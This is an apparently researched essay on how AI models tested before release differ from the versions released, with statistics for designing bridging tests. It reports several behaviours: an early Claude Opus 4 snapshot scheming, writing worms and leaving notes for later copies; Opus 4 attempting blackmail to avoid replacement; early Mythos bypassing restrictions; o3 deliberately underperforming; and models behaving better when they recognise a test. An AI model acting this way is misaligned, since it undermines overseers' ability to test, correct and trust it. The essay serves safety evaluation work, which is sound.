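Epoch AI's wider comparison also suggests that the April version was more capable than the early one. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found the April version about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which the early version closely matched, was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. However, the two Mythos versions did not take all the same tests, so some of the apparent gap could come from the choice of tests. For example, the index uses an early-version score for one Microsoft benchmark and an April score for ExploitBench, which measures attacks on a browser's JavaScript engine.

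### The documented cases

The table lists the cases where a later version of a model scored higher on a dangerous capability test than an earlier version had, or where someone at the developer said it would.

| Model and versions | Test | Earlier version | Later version | Runs | What changed in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: early versions, then the deployed model (2023) | Surviving and copying itself without help | Ineffective | No published retest | Not published | Longer context and better problem solving, according to OpenAI |
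| o1: near-final checkpoint, then the release (2024) | MLE-bench (machine learning competitions) | 24% | No published retest; an employee expected better | Ten attempts per competition | Following formats and instructions |
| Claude Mythos Preview: early checkpoint, then a newer one (2026) | "The Last Ones" | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 each | Not fully disclosed |
| The same two checkpoints | "Cooling Tower" | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 10 each | Not fully disclosed |

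Only the Mythos rows have scores for both the tested checkpoint and the released model. Early versions of Mythos, which Anthropic's staff began using on February 24, sometimes took reckless shortcuts, such as searching for credentials or working around restrictions. Late in training, Anthropic made several adjustments to curb this, but it did not say whether the checkpoint that outsiders tested came before those changes. If the checkpoint did come first, then during the same weeks that Anthropic was training the model to be less reckless, the model also became better at hacking when told to hack.

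The Mythos card also reports that an early snapshot rediscovered 4 of 5 key insights from an unpublished machine learning task, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered 2. The testers said the model had been severely short of time. The released model might have been able to find the fifth insight, but the card gives no score for the final snapshot.

### Late gains in open models

Open models show more precisely which skills change during training, because their developers publish scores for each stage, though mostly on ordinary tests. Suppose the Allen Institute for AI had tested Olmo 3 for dangerous capabilities after preference tuning, then released Olmo 3.1. Based on the published scores, the tested version would have scored 33.7 points lower than the release on following precise instructions, 7.4 lower on competition math and 1.4 lower on programming. The two versions would have scored nearly the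 same on advanced science questions.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had a larger gap between two models built on the same base. R1, released in January 2025, solved about 80% of the problems in a 2024 math competition, while V3, which had less reinforcement learning, solved about 39%. On real software problems the gap was much smaller, about 49% against 42%. R1 and V3 are separate products rather than two late checkpoints, and a few weeks of final adjustments would normally change scores less. But they are another reason not to rely on an unchanged base model, which OpenAI also pointed to in its o3-mini card.

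In these runs, late training improved instruction following and long reasoning the most, and added little factual knowledge. Early tests of what a model knows about pathogens should therefore be fairly reliable, but tests of whether it can carry out a long attack are much less reliable when run early.

### Why long tasks show the largest jumps

A simple calculation suggests why the Mythos gap appeared on a cyber range. Suppose that a model completes each step of an attack with probability q, and that one failed step ends the attempt. The chance of finishing all 32 steps is

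q^32.

Raising the per-step success rate q from 96.3% to 98.4% doubles the rate of complete takeovers, from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10.

The calculation is crude, since a model can retry a failed step and some steps are much harder than others. It predicts that the earlier checkpoint would complete 18 steps on average, but AISI counted 22. The three successful attempts account for 96 of the steps, so the seven failed ones averaged nearly 18, while the calculation predicts about 12. This suggests that the failures came at a few hard steps, well into the attack. Late training that gets a model past one of those steps could greatly raise its completion rate without making the model much better in general.

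Shorter tests can miss the difference. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench hacking challenges that Anthropic ran, on all ten tries. A bridging test made of those challenges couldn't have detected a further gain, because the score was already at the maximum. AISI's short tasks have the same problem. Mythos Preview completed the six longest every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and AISI says that without the limit, success rates become too high to calculate a time horizon. A developer that reports no change between two versions should also report how close both were to the maximum score.

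### Does the model gain ability, or just use it better?

A later model may score higher because it can do something the earlier one couldn't do under any conditions, or because it does with ordinary prompting what the earlier one would have done with more help. Late training can therefore raise s(M, e), the score under a particular method of elicitation, without raising C(M), the best score under any method.

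More thorough elicitation of the near-final o1 checkpoint could probably have predicted much of what the release could do, because the late training targeted formatting faults that US AISI and UK AISI had partly worked around. For GPT-4, elicitation could not have closed the whole gap between the tested and released versions, because no prompt lets a model read more text than its context window allows.

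It is hard to say whether the newer Mythos checkpoint could do anything the earlier one couldn't. The earlier checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" three times, so it could carry out the whole attack, though the newer one did so more often. The earlier checkpoint never finished the "Cooling Tower" range, but it might have with a larger budget. AISI found that performance kept improving up to the 100 million token limit and expected further gains beyond it. An attacker with money could buy those extra tokens, so a developer that relies on an early checkpoint has a strong reason to test it with a generous token budget.

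### How common are such gaps?

The four cases in the table cannot answer this, partly because of how they came to light. Readers noticed o1's scores because they looked wrong. The Mythos gap is known because AISI got access to a second checkpoint and chose to publish the comparison. A developer that reran its tests and found no change would have had less to announce, and one that found a large gain might have preferred not to announce it. Nobody knows which of these two kinds of result goes unreported more often.

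For many outside tests of earlier checkpoints, such as METR's of GPT-4.5 and the British institute's of Claude Sonnet 4.5, no one has published a repeat on the released model under the same conditions. miclchen warns more generally that the versions given to outside evaluators could differ meaningfully from those the public gets.

Developers probably have much of the missing data. OpenAI wrote that it ran dangerous capability tests on o3-mini throughout training and in a final sweep before launch, which should have produced scores for several versions. The published card gives results from only one checkpoint for each test, so readers can't compare the near-final version with the final one. Anthropic should have such scores for all six snapshots of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

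To make such scores comparable, a developer would have to publish both versions' results on the same tests, with the same scaffolding, token budget and number of attempts. For example, GPT-5.5 always solved five of AISI's six longest tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, but it solved the sixth on every attempt only after AISI removed the limit. Someone who compared a checkpoint's score with the limit to the release's score without it would see a gain that had nothing to do with training. The developer would also have to publish both scores for every release, including those where nothing changed, because a collection of striking cases can't show how often late training makes no difference.

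Outsiders could collect some of this without a developer's help. A group that tested an early checkpoint can usually run the same tasks on the public model after launch, when it no longer has a deadline, as long as the model's safeguards don't block the tasks. It would still need the developer to say how much training separated the two versions. With Olmo 3, where every stage is public, anyone could run a set of hacking tasks on each checkpoint today. But a 32-billion-parameter open model may solve so few of the hard tasks at any stage that its gains would not show.

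## Released models that scored lower than the version tested

Mythos Preview became better at hacking between its first outside tests and its release to partners, but some other models scored lower at release than an earlier version had. A score can fall while the ability behind it stays the same, so the cause of the fall matters. If the ability fell too, a developer that relied on the earlier score would have overestimated the released model, which seems less dangerous than underestimating it.

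### OpenAI's o3 before and after release

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released a model of that name on April 16, 2025. The clearest comparison comes from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require a model to infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. ARC Prize reported the December puzzle scores in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) and the later ones in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models* gives the other December figures in the table. For the released model, Beebom gives the science and programming scores, and Gülen's *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (2025) gives the score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems that Epoch AI maintains.

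| Test | December 2024 version | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles) | 75.7% with 6 attempts per task; 87.5% with 1,024 | 41% at low reasoning effort; 53% at medium |
| FrontierMath (research-level math) | 25.2% | About 10% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 87.7% | 83.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 71.7% | 69.1% |

The puzzle gap is too large to be due to chance, even with only 100 tasks. At medium effort, the released model returned answers to 93 of them, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. If all seven had been correct, the model would have scored 60%.

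The settings did differ a lot, though. "Low compute" for the December version meant six attempts per task, about 335,000 tokens in all, while "low" for the released model is a setting that limits how long it reasons. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* sets the December version's 76% at "low compute" against the released model's 41% at "low", but the two labels refer to different things. At high compute, the December version used about 57 million tokens per task, at an estimated cost of $4,560. (ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 to solve one.)

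ARC Prize also ran the released model at high effort, but the model answered only 37 of the 100 tasks, 82% of them correctly. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because the answers that came back first were more often correct, so the partial score was probably too high. These runs don't show how the released o3 would do with far more computing power.

OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the December one. The released model accepted images, had less computing power available for each answer, and had been fine-tuned for chat and other products. OpenAI had also trained the December version on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training tasks, and said it did not train the released model directly on the puzzles. The 100 tasks in the table were not public, but practice on similar puzzles probably helped. ARC Prize said in December that it had not tested a version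 without that practice, so it couldn't say how much the practice helped.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI also said that the released model was smaller and had a different architecture. In Gülen's account, the compute tiers were smaller, rather than the model. A smaller model may have lost ability, whereas a lower compute tier only limits how much of the model's ability OpenAI offers to users.

#### The FrontierMath score

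On FrontierMath, the released model may have lost much less than the gap between the two figures. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said that o3 scored over 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings". Gülen reports that OpenAI's published results also included a lower-bound score, which Epoch AI found to match its own result of about 10%. So the December version seems to have scored about as low as the released one when OpenAI ran it with less aggressive settings. Wenda Zhou, also of OpenAI, instead attributed the difference to the company optimizing the released model for speed and real-world use.

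*OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) points out that the test had changed too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says that OpenAI may have used 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. If the larger set contains the smaller one, that difference alone can't account for the gap. The released model's score of 10% on 290 problems means it solved about 29. Even if all 29 were in the smaller set, it would have scored 16% on OpenAI's set, still well below 25%. Epoch AI lists more computing power and a stronger scaffold as other possible reasons.

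Results for o3-mini suggest that such settings can change a score substantially. OpenAI reported one FrontierMath score of about 10% or less for the model and another above 25%, while Epoch AI measured 11% in its own test.

OpenAI had also funded the benchmark, and Fortune (2025) described the funding as part of "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". OpenAI had access to some of the problems, so familiarity with them is another possible explanation, but nobody has shown that it trained o3 on them.

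#### What the o3 gap means for safety tests

Running a model many times and taking its most common answer can raise its score without any change to the weights. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and no particular wrong answer more than 10% of the time, the most common of 1,024 answers is almost certainly right. A user with enough money could send the released o3 the same question a thousand times and count the answers. The expensive December settings are therefore more informative for a safety test than the default ones, because they come closer to what a determined user could get. OpenAI was also planning to release a more powerful variant, o3-pro, within weeks, so a low score for the April model could soon have understated what customers could buy.

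o3 is an imperfect example of a checkpoint-to-release gap. The December version was a different model, not just an earlier save of the released one, and ARC Prize was not testing for danger. OpenAI did not base its safety decision on the December scores either. It ran dangerous capability tests on intermediate checkpoints during training and finished with automated tests of the launch candidates.

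The puzzle scores are also weak evidence of how the two versions compare at hacking. Given twelve attempts per task, o3 solved 68% of OpenAI's collegiate capture-the-flag tasks and 59% of the professional ones, while the o1 checkpoint had solved 13% of each. OpenAI attributed the improvement to better tool use and the ability to keep working through long attempts. Fine-tuning for products may have lowered o3's puzzle scores and raised its hacking scores. OpenAI's system card has no hacking score for the December version, so outsiders can't check.

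A developer's purpose can influence whether the tested version scores higher or lower than the released one. In December, OpenAI was promoting o3, so it had good reason to spend heavily on each answer. Gülen mentions a related case at Meta, which admitted publicizing benchmark scores from a different version of a model than the one developers could use. A company trying to clear a model for release has no commercial reason to pay for a thousand attempts per task, although they would be most useful in a safety test.

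### The Claude Opus 4 snapshot that Apollo advised against releasing

Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 before Anthropic released the model in May 2025. When deception would help it reach its goal, the snapshot schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing it, even for use inside the company. It tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

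Anthropic published Apollo's findings in the model's system card and attributed them largely, but not entirely, to a fault it had not yet fixed in that snapshot. The model was too ready to follow harmful instructions in its system prompt, partly because Anthropic had accidentally left out training data meant to prevent this. Most of Apollo's worrying scenarios included system prompts that pushed the model toward misbehavior, much like those Apollo had used on o1, so a model with this fault would do badly in them.

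Anthropic then trained the model further and found that the fault had largely gone. It judged the released Opus 4 to be roughly as prone to strategic deception as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 3, at least where the system prompt doesn't clearly call for deception. Apollo did not repeat its assessment on the released model, so the evidence of improvement comes from Anthropic's own tests of related behavior.

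Anthropic's tests did not show that the problem had disappeared. In one invented scenario, Opus 4 learned from company emails that an engineer was about to replace it with another model and was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in 84% of runs, even when the emails described the replacement as sharing its values. Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the figure doesn't predict how often this would happen in ordinary use.

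The snapshot and the released model differed in propensity, not capability. Training a model to resist a harmful system prompt doesn't remove its knowledge of how to write a worm. If the early snapshot could do something dangerous, Anthropic should assume that the released model could do it too once somebody got past its refusals. The early result is therefore useful evidence of what Opus 4 can do, but poor evidence of how often the released model deceives people.

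Testing only the released weights would have left no time to correct the fault. If Apollo had repeated its tests, the results would have shown whether the correction worked on the same scenarios.

### Lower scores that hide the same ability

Later versions of a model sometimes score lower because they refuse to answer, as happened with Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI asked o3 and o4-mini long written questions about the stages of making a biological weapon. The helpful-only versions scored above 20% at every stage, while the launch candidates consistently refused all the operational planning steps.

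On ordinary programming, where the model has little reason to refuse, the released o3 scored only slightly lower than the helpful-only version. It solved 69.1% of the SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with 71%. Without a helpful-only version, a developer may mistake new refusals for lost ability.

#### When a model recognizes the test

A model's ability to recognize that it is in a test is harder to correct for. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that, during one training run, the share of cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned a test of its alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. They also found that greater awareness of the test led models to take fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, and that lower awareness led them to take more.

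A simple example shows how this distorts a comparison between two versions. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognizes 2% of tests, the measured rate of misbehavior is

(1 − 0.02) × 10% = 9.8%.

If it recognizes 20.6% of them, the measured rate is 7.9%. The later version would seem to misbehave about a fifth less often, even though its behavior toward real users had not changed.

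Recognition at that level can't explain very large improvements. In the same study, OpenAI trained o3 specifically to avoid covert actions, and the rate fell from 13% to 0.4%. Under the assumptions above, the model would have had to recognize about 97% of the tests for recognition alone to produce that drop. But OpenAI and Apollo said they couldn't rule out that recognition accounted for part of it. Written reasoning also gives only a minimum rate of recognition, because a model may treat a situation as a test without mentioning it.

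When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, also in September 2025, the model remarked in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit that it might be in a test. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with recognizing a test, misbehavior increased in some evaluations. This is more direct evidence than written reasoning that a good result can depend partly on the model recognizing the test.

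By early 2026, models' ability to recognize tests was limiting what outside testers could conclude. That January, Apollo tested two checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 and found no extreme misbehavior, but the model's output so often mentioned being in a test that Apollo didn't consider the results much evidence either way. The International AI Safety Report, published by a large group of experts in February, also concluded that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which made safety testing before release less reliable.

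A model can also score lower on capability tests if it has a reason to do badly. In one of Apollo's scenarios, o3 underperformed on purpose even though its system prompt gave it no goal to protect. METR saw no sign of deliberate underperformance in o3's outputs during its own tests, but cautioned that the outputs wouldn't necessarily reveal it. According to OpenAI's summary, METR thought that tests of a fully trained model could give only limited assurance, and that testing during development might be important.

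An earlier checkpoint that rarely recognizes tests may show more clearly how a model behaves when it detects no monitoring, although it lacks later corrections. A developer could make the two versions easier to compare by publishing how often each recognizes tests beside its misbehavior rate. A halved misbehavior rate would be much more credible as an improvement if recognition stayed level than if it rose tenfold.

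### When an early score is a safe overestimate

Suppose that a developer tests an early checkpoint K with thorough elicitation and finds that it scores below a capability threshold. It then releases a model R, which scores lower still at its default settings. The early result is a safe overestimate of the released model only if

C(R) ≤ s(K, e),

meaning that the best score anyone could get from R is no higher than the one K got in the test. R's low default score doesn't establish this, because short reasoning, refusals or deliberate underperformance may be holding it down.

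The inequality is more plausible if the developer spent more effort on K than any misuser is likely to spend on R. It is even more plausible if R also scores lower on tasks it doesn't refuse when given as many attempts and the same tools and extra training. The released o3 might have scored lower on puzzles under those equal conditions, especially if it was a smaller model. ARC Prize's tests couldn't settle this because the December version had both more computing power and practice on the puzzles.

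A test version can overestimate the released model's ability in one area and underestimate it in another. A developer that saw o3's puzzle scores fall might have assumed that its earlier hacking scores were also too high, but late training in tool use could have made the released model better at hacking than the version tested.

For propensity, the rate measured in an early snapshot isn't an upper limit, since further training can make a bad tendency stronger as well as weaker. Apollo's result for the early Opus 4 was high, and a company that held back the model because of it would have erred on the side of caution. But good behavior in the early snapshot would have been weak grounds for releasing a later version. A low rate in the later version is reassuring only if the developer has also checked whether the model recognizes when it is being tested.

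Even a score that overestimates the released model's capabilities can hide a later model's gains if the developer uses it as a baseline. Companies sometimes argue that a new model is safe to release because it is no more capable than the previous one. A new model that scored 60% on the same puzzles would look less capable than the December o3, which scored 75.7%, but it would be seven points above the released o3's 53%.

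## When two versions of a model are materially different

OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the one of the same name it had shown in December. With o1, by contrast, it applied the near-final checkpoint's results to the released model, although the training in between had probably raised some scores. Developers have no shared definition of "materially different" that would settle either case.

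For safety purposes, a difference between two versions is material if it could change a decision that rests on the test results. A developer usually has to judge this before testing the second version, so it looks for signs that are easier to observe, such as whether the base model is the same, how much training it has added, how far scores have moved, whether the risk category would change, or whether people will use the model differently.

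### Five definitions

Under the simplest definition, two versions are the same if they share a base model. OpenAI cited the unchanged base model when it defended the o1 results. This definition counts the changes most likely to add factual knowledge, such as knowledge of pathogens, but ignores all post-training, including the training that made o1 follow instructions better.

A developer can also measure the extra training in days or computing power. This amount is easy to record and hard to dispute, but it predicts little about how much a model's capabilities change. Olmo 3's composite math score rose 21 points during a day and a half of midtraining, while its programming score did not change during 21 extra days of reinforcement learning.

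Two versions of a model can be defined as materially different when their test scores differ. This definition relates directly to what the model can do, and it can reveal changes made without a change of name. OpenAI's o1 card of December 2024 included a test in which users try to trick a math tutor into giving away a solution. GPT-4o resisted 33% of the time. In the o3-mini card eight weeks later, GPT-4o resisted 62% of the time on the same test, because OpenAI had meanwhile trained it to rank instructions by who gave them. The weakness of this definition is that scores also change when a model refuses more tasks or recognizes that it is being tested.

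For o3-mini, OpenAI came close to defining a material difference as a change in risk category. It wrote that the "risk recommendations" based on the near-final checkpoint remained valid for the final one, a narrower and clearer claim than its statement that o1's earlier results were "applicable". The category determines the safeguards, so a developer can save work by ignoring smaller changes. But models in the same category can differ a lot. OpenAI rated both o1-preview and the o1 checkpoint Low, though the checkpoint solved about half as many collegiate hacking tasks. A developer that looks only at categories won't notice a model moving toward the top of one, and it can't be sure that a model has stayed in its category without testing it.

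Under the last definition, two versions are materially different if people will use the model in a new way, for example with a new tool or more computing power per answer. This covers changes that leave the weights alone, which the other definitions can easily miss. On its own it is too sensitive, since almost every product update changes how people use a model.

### Five hard cases

The table applies each definition to the same five changes.

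| Change | Base model | Extra training | Score | Risk category | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More instruction-following training | Same | Same, if brief | Different, mainly on tasks with tools | Different only near a threshold | Same |
| Far more reasoning time, as with o1 pro | Same | Same | Usually different on hard tasks | Different only near a threshold | Different |
| Added refusal training | Same | Same, if brief | Lower, even if ability is unchanged | Same, if the developer rates a helpful-only version | Same |
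| Compressed version | Same | Same | Same or slightly lower | Usually the same | Same, unless more people can run it |
| Same weights with a new tool | Same | Same | Different on tasks that need the tool | Different only near a threshold | Different |

The base-model and extra-training definitions are the easiest to apply, but they treat all five changes as immaterial if the training is brief. They would not have covered what people disputed about o1.

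thezvi asked whether o1 pro was a different model. By its weights it probably wasn't, but a test of o1 at ordinary settings could still understate what o1 pro's customers got. A developer can avoid the question by testing at the most expensive setting it plans to sell, since a safety rating that holds there should also hold at cheaper settings.

OpenAI planned to give o3-mini a new tool by letting it search the web in ChatGPT. It expected this to be safe, citing the model's results on jailbreaks and on following the right person's instructions. Those results measure how well the model resists manipulation, but they don't measure how much more it could help a misuser with a search engine. OpenAI had some evidence on that from its red teamers, who could use a near-final checkpoint that browsed the web and did so in about a fifth of their attempts.

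Compression makes a model cheaper to run, so it can make the model more dangerous for the same money even though it looks harmless in the table. Suppose a model solves a hacking task in 5% of attempts and an attacker can afford 12 attempts, which gives a 46% chance of at least one success. If compression halves the cost of each attempt and lowers the success rate to 4.5%, the attacker can afford 24 attempts, and the chance rises to 67%.

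A rule that combines score and use handles these cases best. Under this rule, two versions differ materially if the later one does better on dangerous tasks by more than a set margin when the developer runs it with the tools, settings and budget that a determined user could get. Refusal training can make a real difference to what ordinary users see, but the developer should compare capability using versions that don't refuse.

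### Triggers in company frameworks

Company frameworks use different wording because their writers were mostly deciding how long a developer can wait between rounds of testing. The policy that Anthropic (2023) adopted that September required the company to evaluate its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. A fourfold increase means that the model performs as well as if the developer had trained the old one with four times the computing power, so a better training method can raise effective compute without extra chips.

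Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* followed in May 2024. The company aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It estimated that a sixfold increase was roughly equivalent to making a model 2 to 2.5 times larger. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the schedule was "an 'aim,' not a commitment."

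These triggers could still have protected against late changes. Google DeepMind planned for its alarms to go off while a model was still a sixfold increase, or three months of fine-tuning, short of a dangerous threshold. That buffer would also cover three weeks of training after the test. The protection depends on the developer sizing the buffer correctly, which proved difficult. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy updates page that, in the policy's first year, its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer it had promised, because its methods couldn't predict buffers with confidence.

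Anthropic then lengthened the interval because it had found that testing every three months led teams to favor frequent evaluations over thorough ones. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment of any model "notably more capable" than the last model to receive one. This meant at least a fourfold gain in effective compute on automated tests in risky areas, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and better elicitation. Anthropic used elapsed time for the second criterion because it could not measure how much those improvements added. Models below the standard needed no further testing, although the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could order an assessment anyway. A few weeks of late training would rarely have met the standard. In practice, Anthropic tested much more than the policy required, including six snapshots of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

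The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer has a trigger based on compute or time. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and adds a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public. The policy doesn't set a numerical threshold for "significantly". Because the comparison is with Anthropic's other models, a released model could be far ahead of its own tested checkpoint without requiring an extra analysis, as long as it wasn't far ahead of the company's best earlier model.

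Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, comes closest to comparing a checkpoint with its successor. When the company finishes a post-training run, it compares checkpoints with the last one that had a full assessment. It looks at where the model came from, its size, the kinds of input it accepts and its scores on general benchmarks. A new version needs another full assessment if it meets both of these conditions:

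- It has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.
- Google DeepMind believes the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable.

To check the second condition, the company may run lighter versions of its dangerous capability tests to confirm that the model remains below its thresholds.

This structure is sensible because it ignores gains that couldn't affect the decision. But Google sets no figure for a "material" increase and judges both conditions itself. The updated Deep Think mode, released two months before this wording, scored far higher on ARC-AGI-2 than Gemini 3 Pro, the model whose evaluations Google said still applied. If a new mode counts as a new version, a gap that large would surely count as a material increase. Under the second condition, Google could still have skipped the full assessment by concluding that its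 reasons for accepting the risk were unaffected.

### Definitions in law

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models address when two versions count as the same model, mainly to establish who is responsible for it. They treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pretraining run and including everything the same developer does to the model afterwards, before or after release. The near-final o1 and the released o1 are therefore one model under the guidelines. This stops a developer from escaping its duties by calling an update a new model, but it is not evidence that the two versions would score alike on capability tests.

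A company that modifies another company's model generally becomes responsible for the result only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25 operations. Someone could remove the refusals from an open model with a tiny fraction of that compute.

California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The legislators did not define the phrase, but each large developer has to explain in its published framework how it decides whether a version qualifies. Google DeepMind uses almost the same phrase, "substantial modification", for versions that meet its two conditions.

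Suppose a developer trains its model for three more weeks after testing it, and the model's score on hacking tasks rises from 50% to 60%. The table shows how each wording treats this change.

| Wording | Main purpose | Is the change material? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: fourfold effective compute or three months | Spacing evaluations | Probably not |
| Google DeepMind, 2024: sixfold effective compute or three months of fine-tuning | Spacing evaluations | Probably not |
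| Anthropic, 2025: fourfold effective compute or six months of fine-tuning | Spacing evaluations | Probably not |
| Google DeepMind, 2026: a material gain that could undermine the safety reasoning | Deciding when to reassess a new version | The company decides |
| Anthropic, 2026: "significantly more capable" than every model already analyzed | Deciding when to publish an extra analysis | Only if the model is also well ahead of Anthropic's earlier ones |
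| European Commission, 2025: one lifecycle per developer's model | Assigning responsibility | No, it is still the same model |
| SB 53, 2025: "substantially modified" | Requiring a public report | The developer's own criteria decide |

None of these wordings sets a limit on how far apart the scores of a tested checkpoint and its release may be. A developer that wants a limit has to choose one and then run enough tasks to find out whether the two versions are within it.

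### How many tasks it takes

Suppose that the checkpoint solves 50% of the tasks in a test and the released model would solve 60%. A developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. If each version attempts its own set of independent tasks, the number needed per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. With 50% and 60%, this comes to 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 tasks per version. The value 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance.

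Showing that two versions are alike is a different problem. The developer has to pick a margin m and rule out differences larger than m in both directions. If both versions really solve a share p of the tasks, it needs

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 2p(1 − p) / m².

If both versions succeed on about 50% of tasks and the margin is 10 percentage points, an equivalence test needs about 430 tasks per version. A developer concerned only about capability gains can test in one direction, which takes about 310 tasks per version.

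Developers can easily mistake a failure to find a difference between two versions for evidence that the versions are the same. If a developer runs 40 tasks on each version, the test has only about a 15% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%, so it would usually find "no significant difference" even if the rise was real. OpenAI's set of trading-firm puzzles, which isn't a danger test, had 25 questions. If two versions each answered 15 correctly, their true success rates could still differ by about 27 points in either direction. Treating "no significant difference" as a pass also rewards developers for running small tests. Requiring them to show that the difference is below a margin gives them a reason to run larger ones.

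Running both versions on the same tasks makes it much easier to measure the gap between them. Tasks vary in difficulty, so if each version gets different tasks, one may get easier tasks by chance, which adds noise. When the tasks are shared, only those that one version solves and the other doesn't provide information about the gap. In the table, the versions are assumed to disagree on 20% of the tasks.

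| What the developer wants to establish | Different tasks for each version | The same tasks for both |
|---|---|---|
| A rise from 50% to 60% | 385 per version | About 150 |
| A difference of less than 10 points either way | 430 per version | About 170 |
| A gain of less than 10 points | 310 per version | About 125 |

The saving from testing both versions on the same tasks depends on them mostly succeeding and failing together, which is likely for two late checkpoints of one model. If they disagreed on half the tasks, as two coin flips would, using the same tasks would save nothing. Halving the margin to five points roughly quadruples every number in the table.

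Running each task more times doesn't replace adding more tasks. Twenty attempts at each of 40 tasks yield 800 results, but they show only how the versions compare on those 40 tasks. If late training mostly improved attacks on web servers and the set has two such tasks, the gain will barely change the overall score. OpenAI acknowledged a related problem in its o3-mini system card. It calculated confidence intervals by resampling the model's attempts on a fixed set of tasks and warned that such intervals can be too narrow when the set is very small.

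### Designing a bridging test

Google DeepMind's lighter tests are the closest thing to a bridging test in these frameworks. They check that a new version is still below a threshold, which is enough when an automated test measures the dangerous ability well. When a bridging test stands in for a slow study with people, the developer also has to show that the released model is no better than the checkpoint the participants used. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic checked that the final model's scores fell within the distribution of the earlier snapshot's scores. A noisier test makes that check easier to pass, because noise widens the distribution. A margin fixed in advance avoids this problem, and drugmakers use one when they compare a generic medicine with the original.

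#### Which tasks

The tasks should cover every area in which the developer relied on an earlier result, and software should be able to score them. Most tasks in each area should be ones the checkpoint solves only some of the time, because a task it always solves can't reveal a gain. Tasks with several steps and tools should get extra weight, since late training changes performance on them most. If the released model refuses dangerous tasks, the developer should test a helpful-only version made from the final weights, or use harmless tasks that need the same skills.

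If the developer picks tasks because of the checkpoint's scores on them, it shouldn't reuse those scores to compare the checkpoint with the released model. Suppose it keeps only the tasks the checkpoint failed, and the checkpoint solves each of them half the time. The recorded score is 0%, but an identical model would score about 50% on a new run. Running both versions again with the same scaffolding, token budget and number of attempts removes this false gain. If customers will get a new tool or more reasoning time, the released model should also be run with those, because the first comparison measures only the effect of the training.

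#### What margin

The margin should depend on how close the checkpoint came to the alarm level A, the score at which the developer would treat a model as near a threshold. One reasonable choice is half the remaining distance:

m = (A − s(K)) / 2,

where s(K) is the checkpoint's score. If the alarm is at 70% and the checkpoint scored 50%, the margin is 10 points. The other half of the distance allows for errors in the original score and for ability that the elicitation missed. Half is a judgment, and a developer with weak elicitation should choose less.

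If the checkpoint scored 66%, the margin would shrink to 2 points, and ruling out a gain larger than that would take about 3,100 shared tasks. A bridging test that large isn't practical, so the developer should plan to run the full study on the final weights. Anthropic applied similar logic to training in its 2025 policy. When a model was barely below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

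#### When to repeat the full study

Suppose both versions attempt the same 125 tasks and the margin is 10 points. The table gives three possible results with 90% confidence intervals, which leave a 5% risk of error on each side.

| Solved only by the released model | Solved only by the checkpoint | Measured gain | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 11 | 2.4 points | −4.2 to 9.0 | Pass |
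| 16 | 9 | 5.6 points | −0.9 to 12.1 | Unresolved |
| 23 | 2 | 16.8 points | 10.7 to 22.9 | Fail |

Developers are most likely to misread the middle row. The gain there is not statistically significant, but the test hasn't ruled out a gain above the margin. The developer should add tasks and, if the result is still unresolved when time runs out, count it as a failure.

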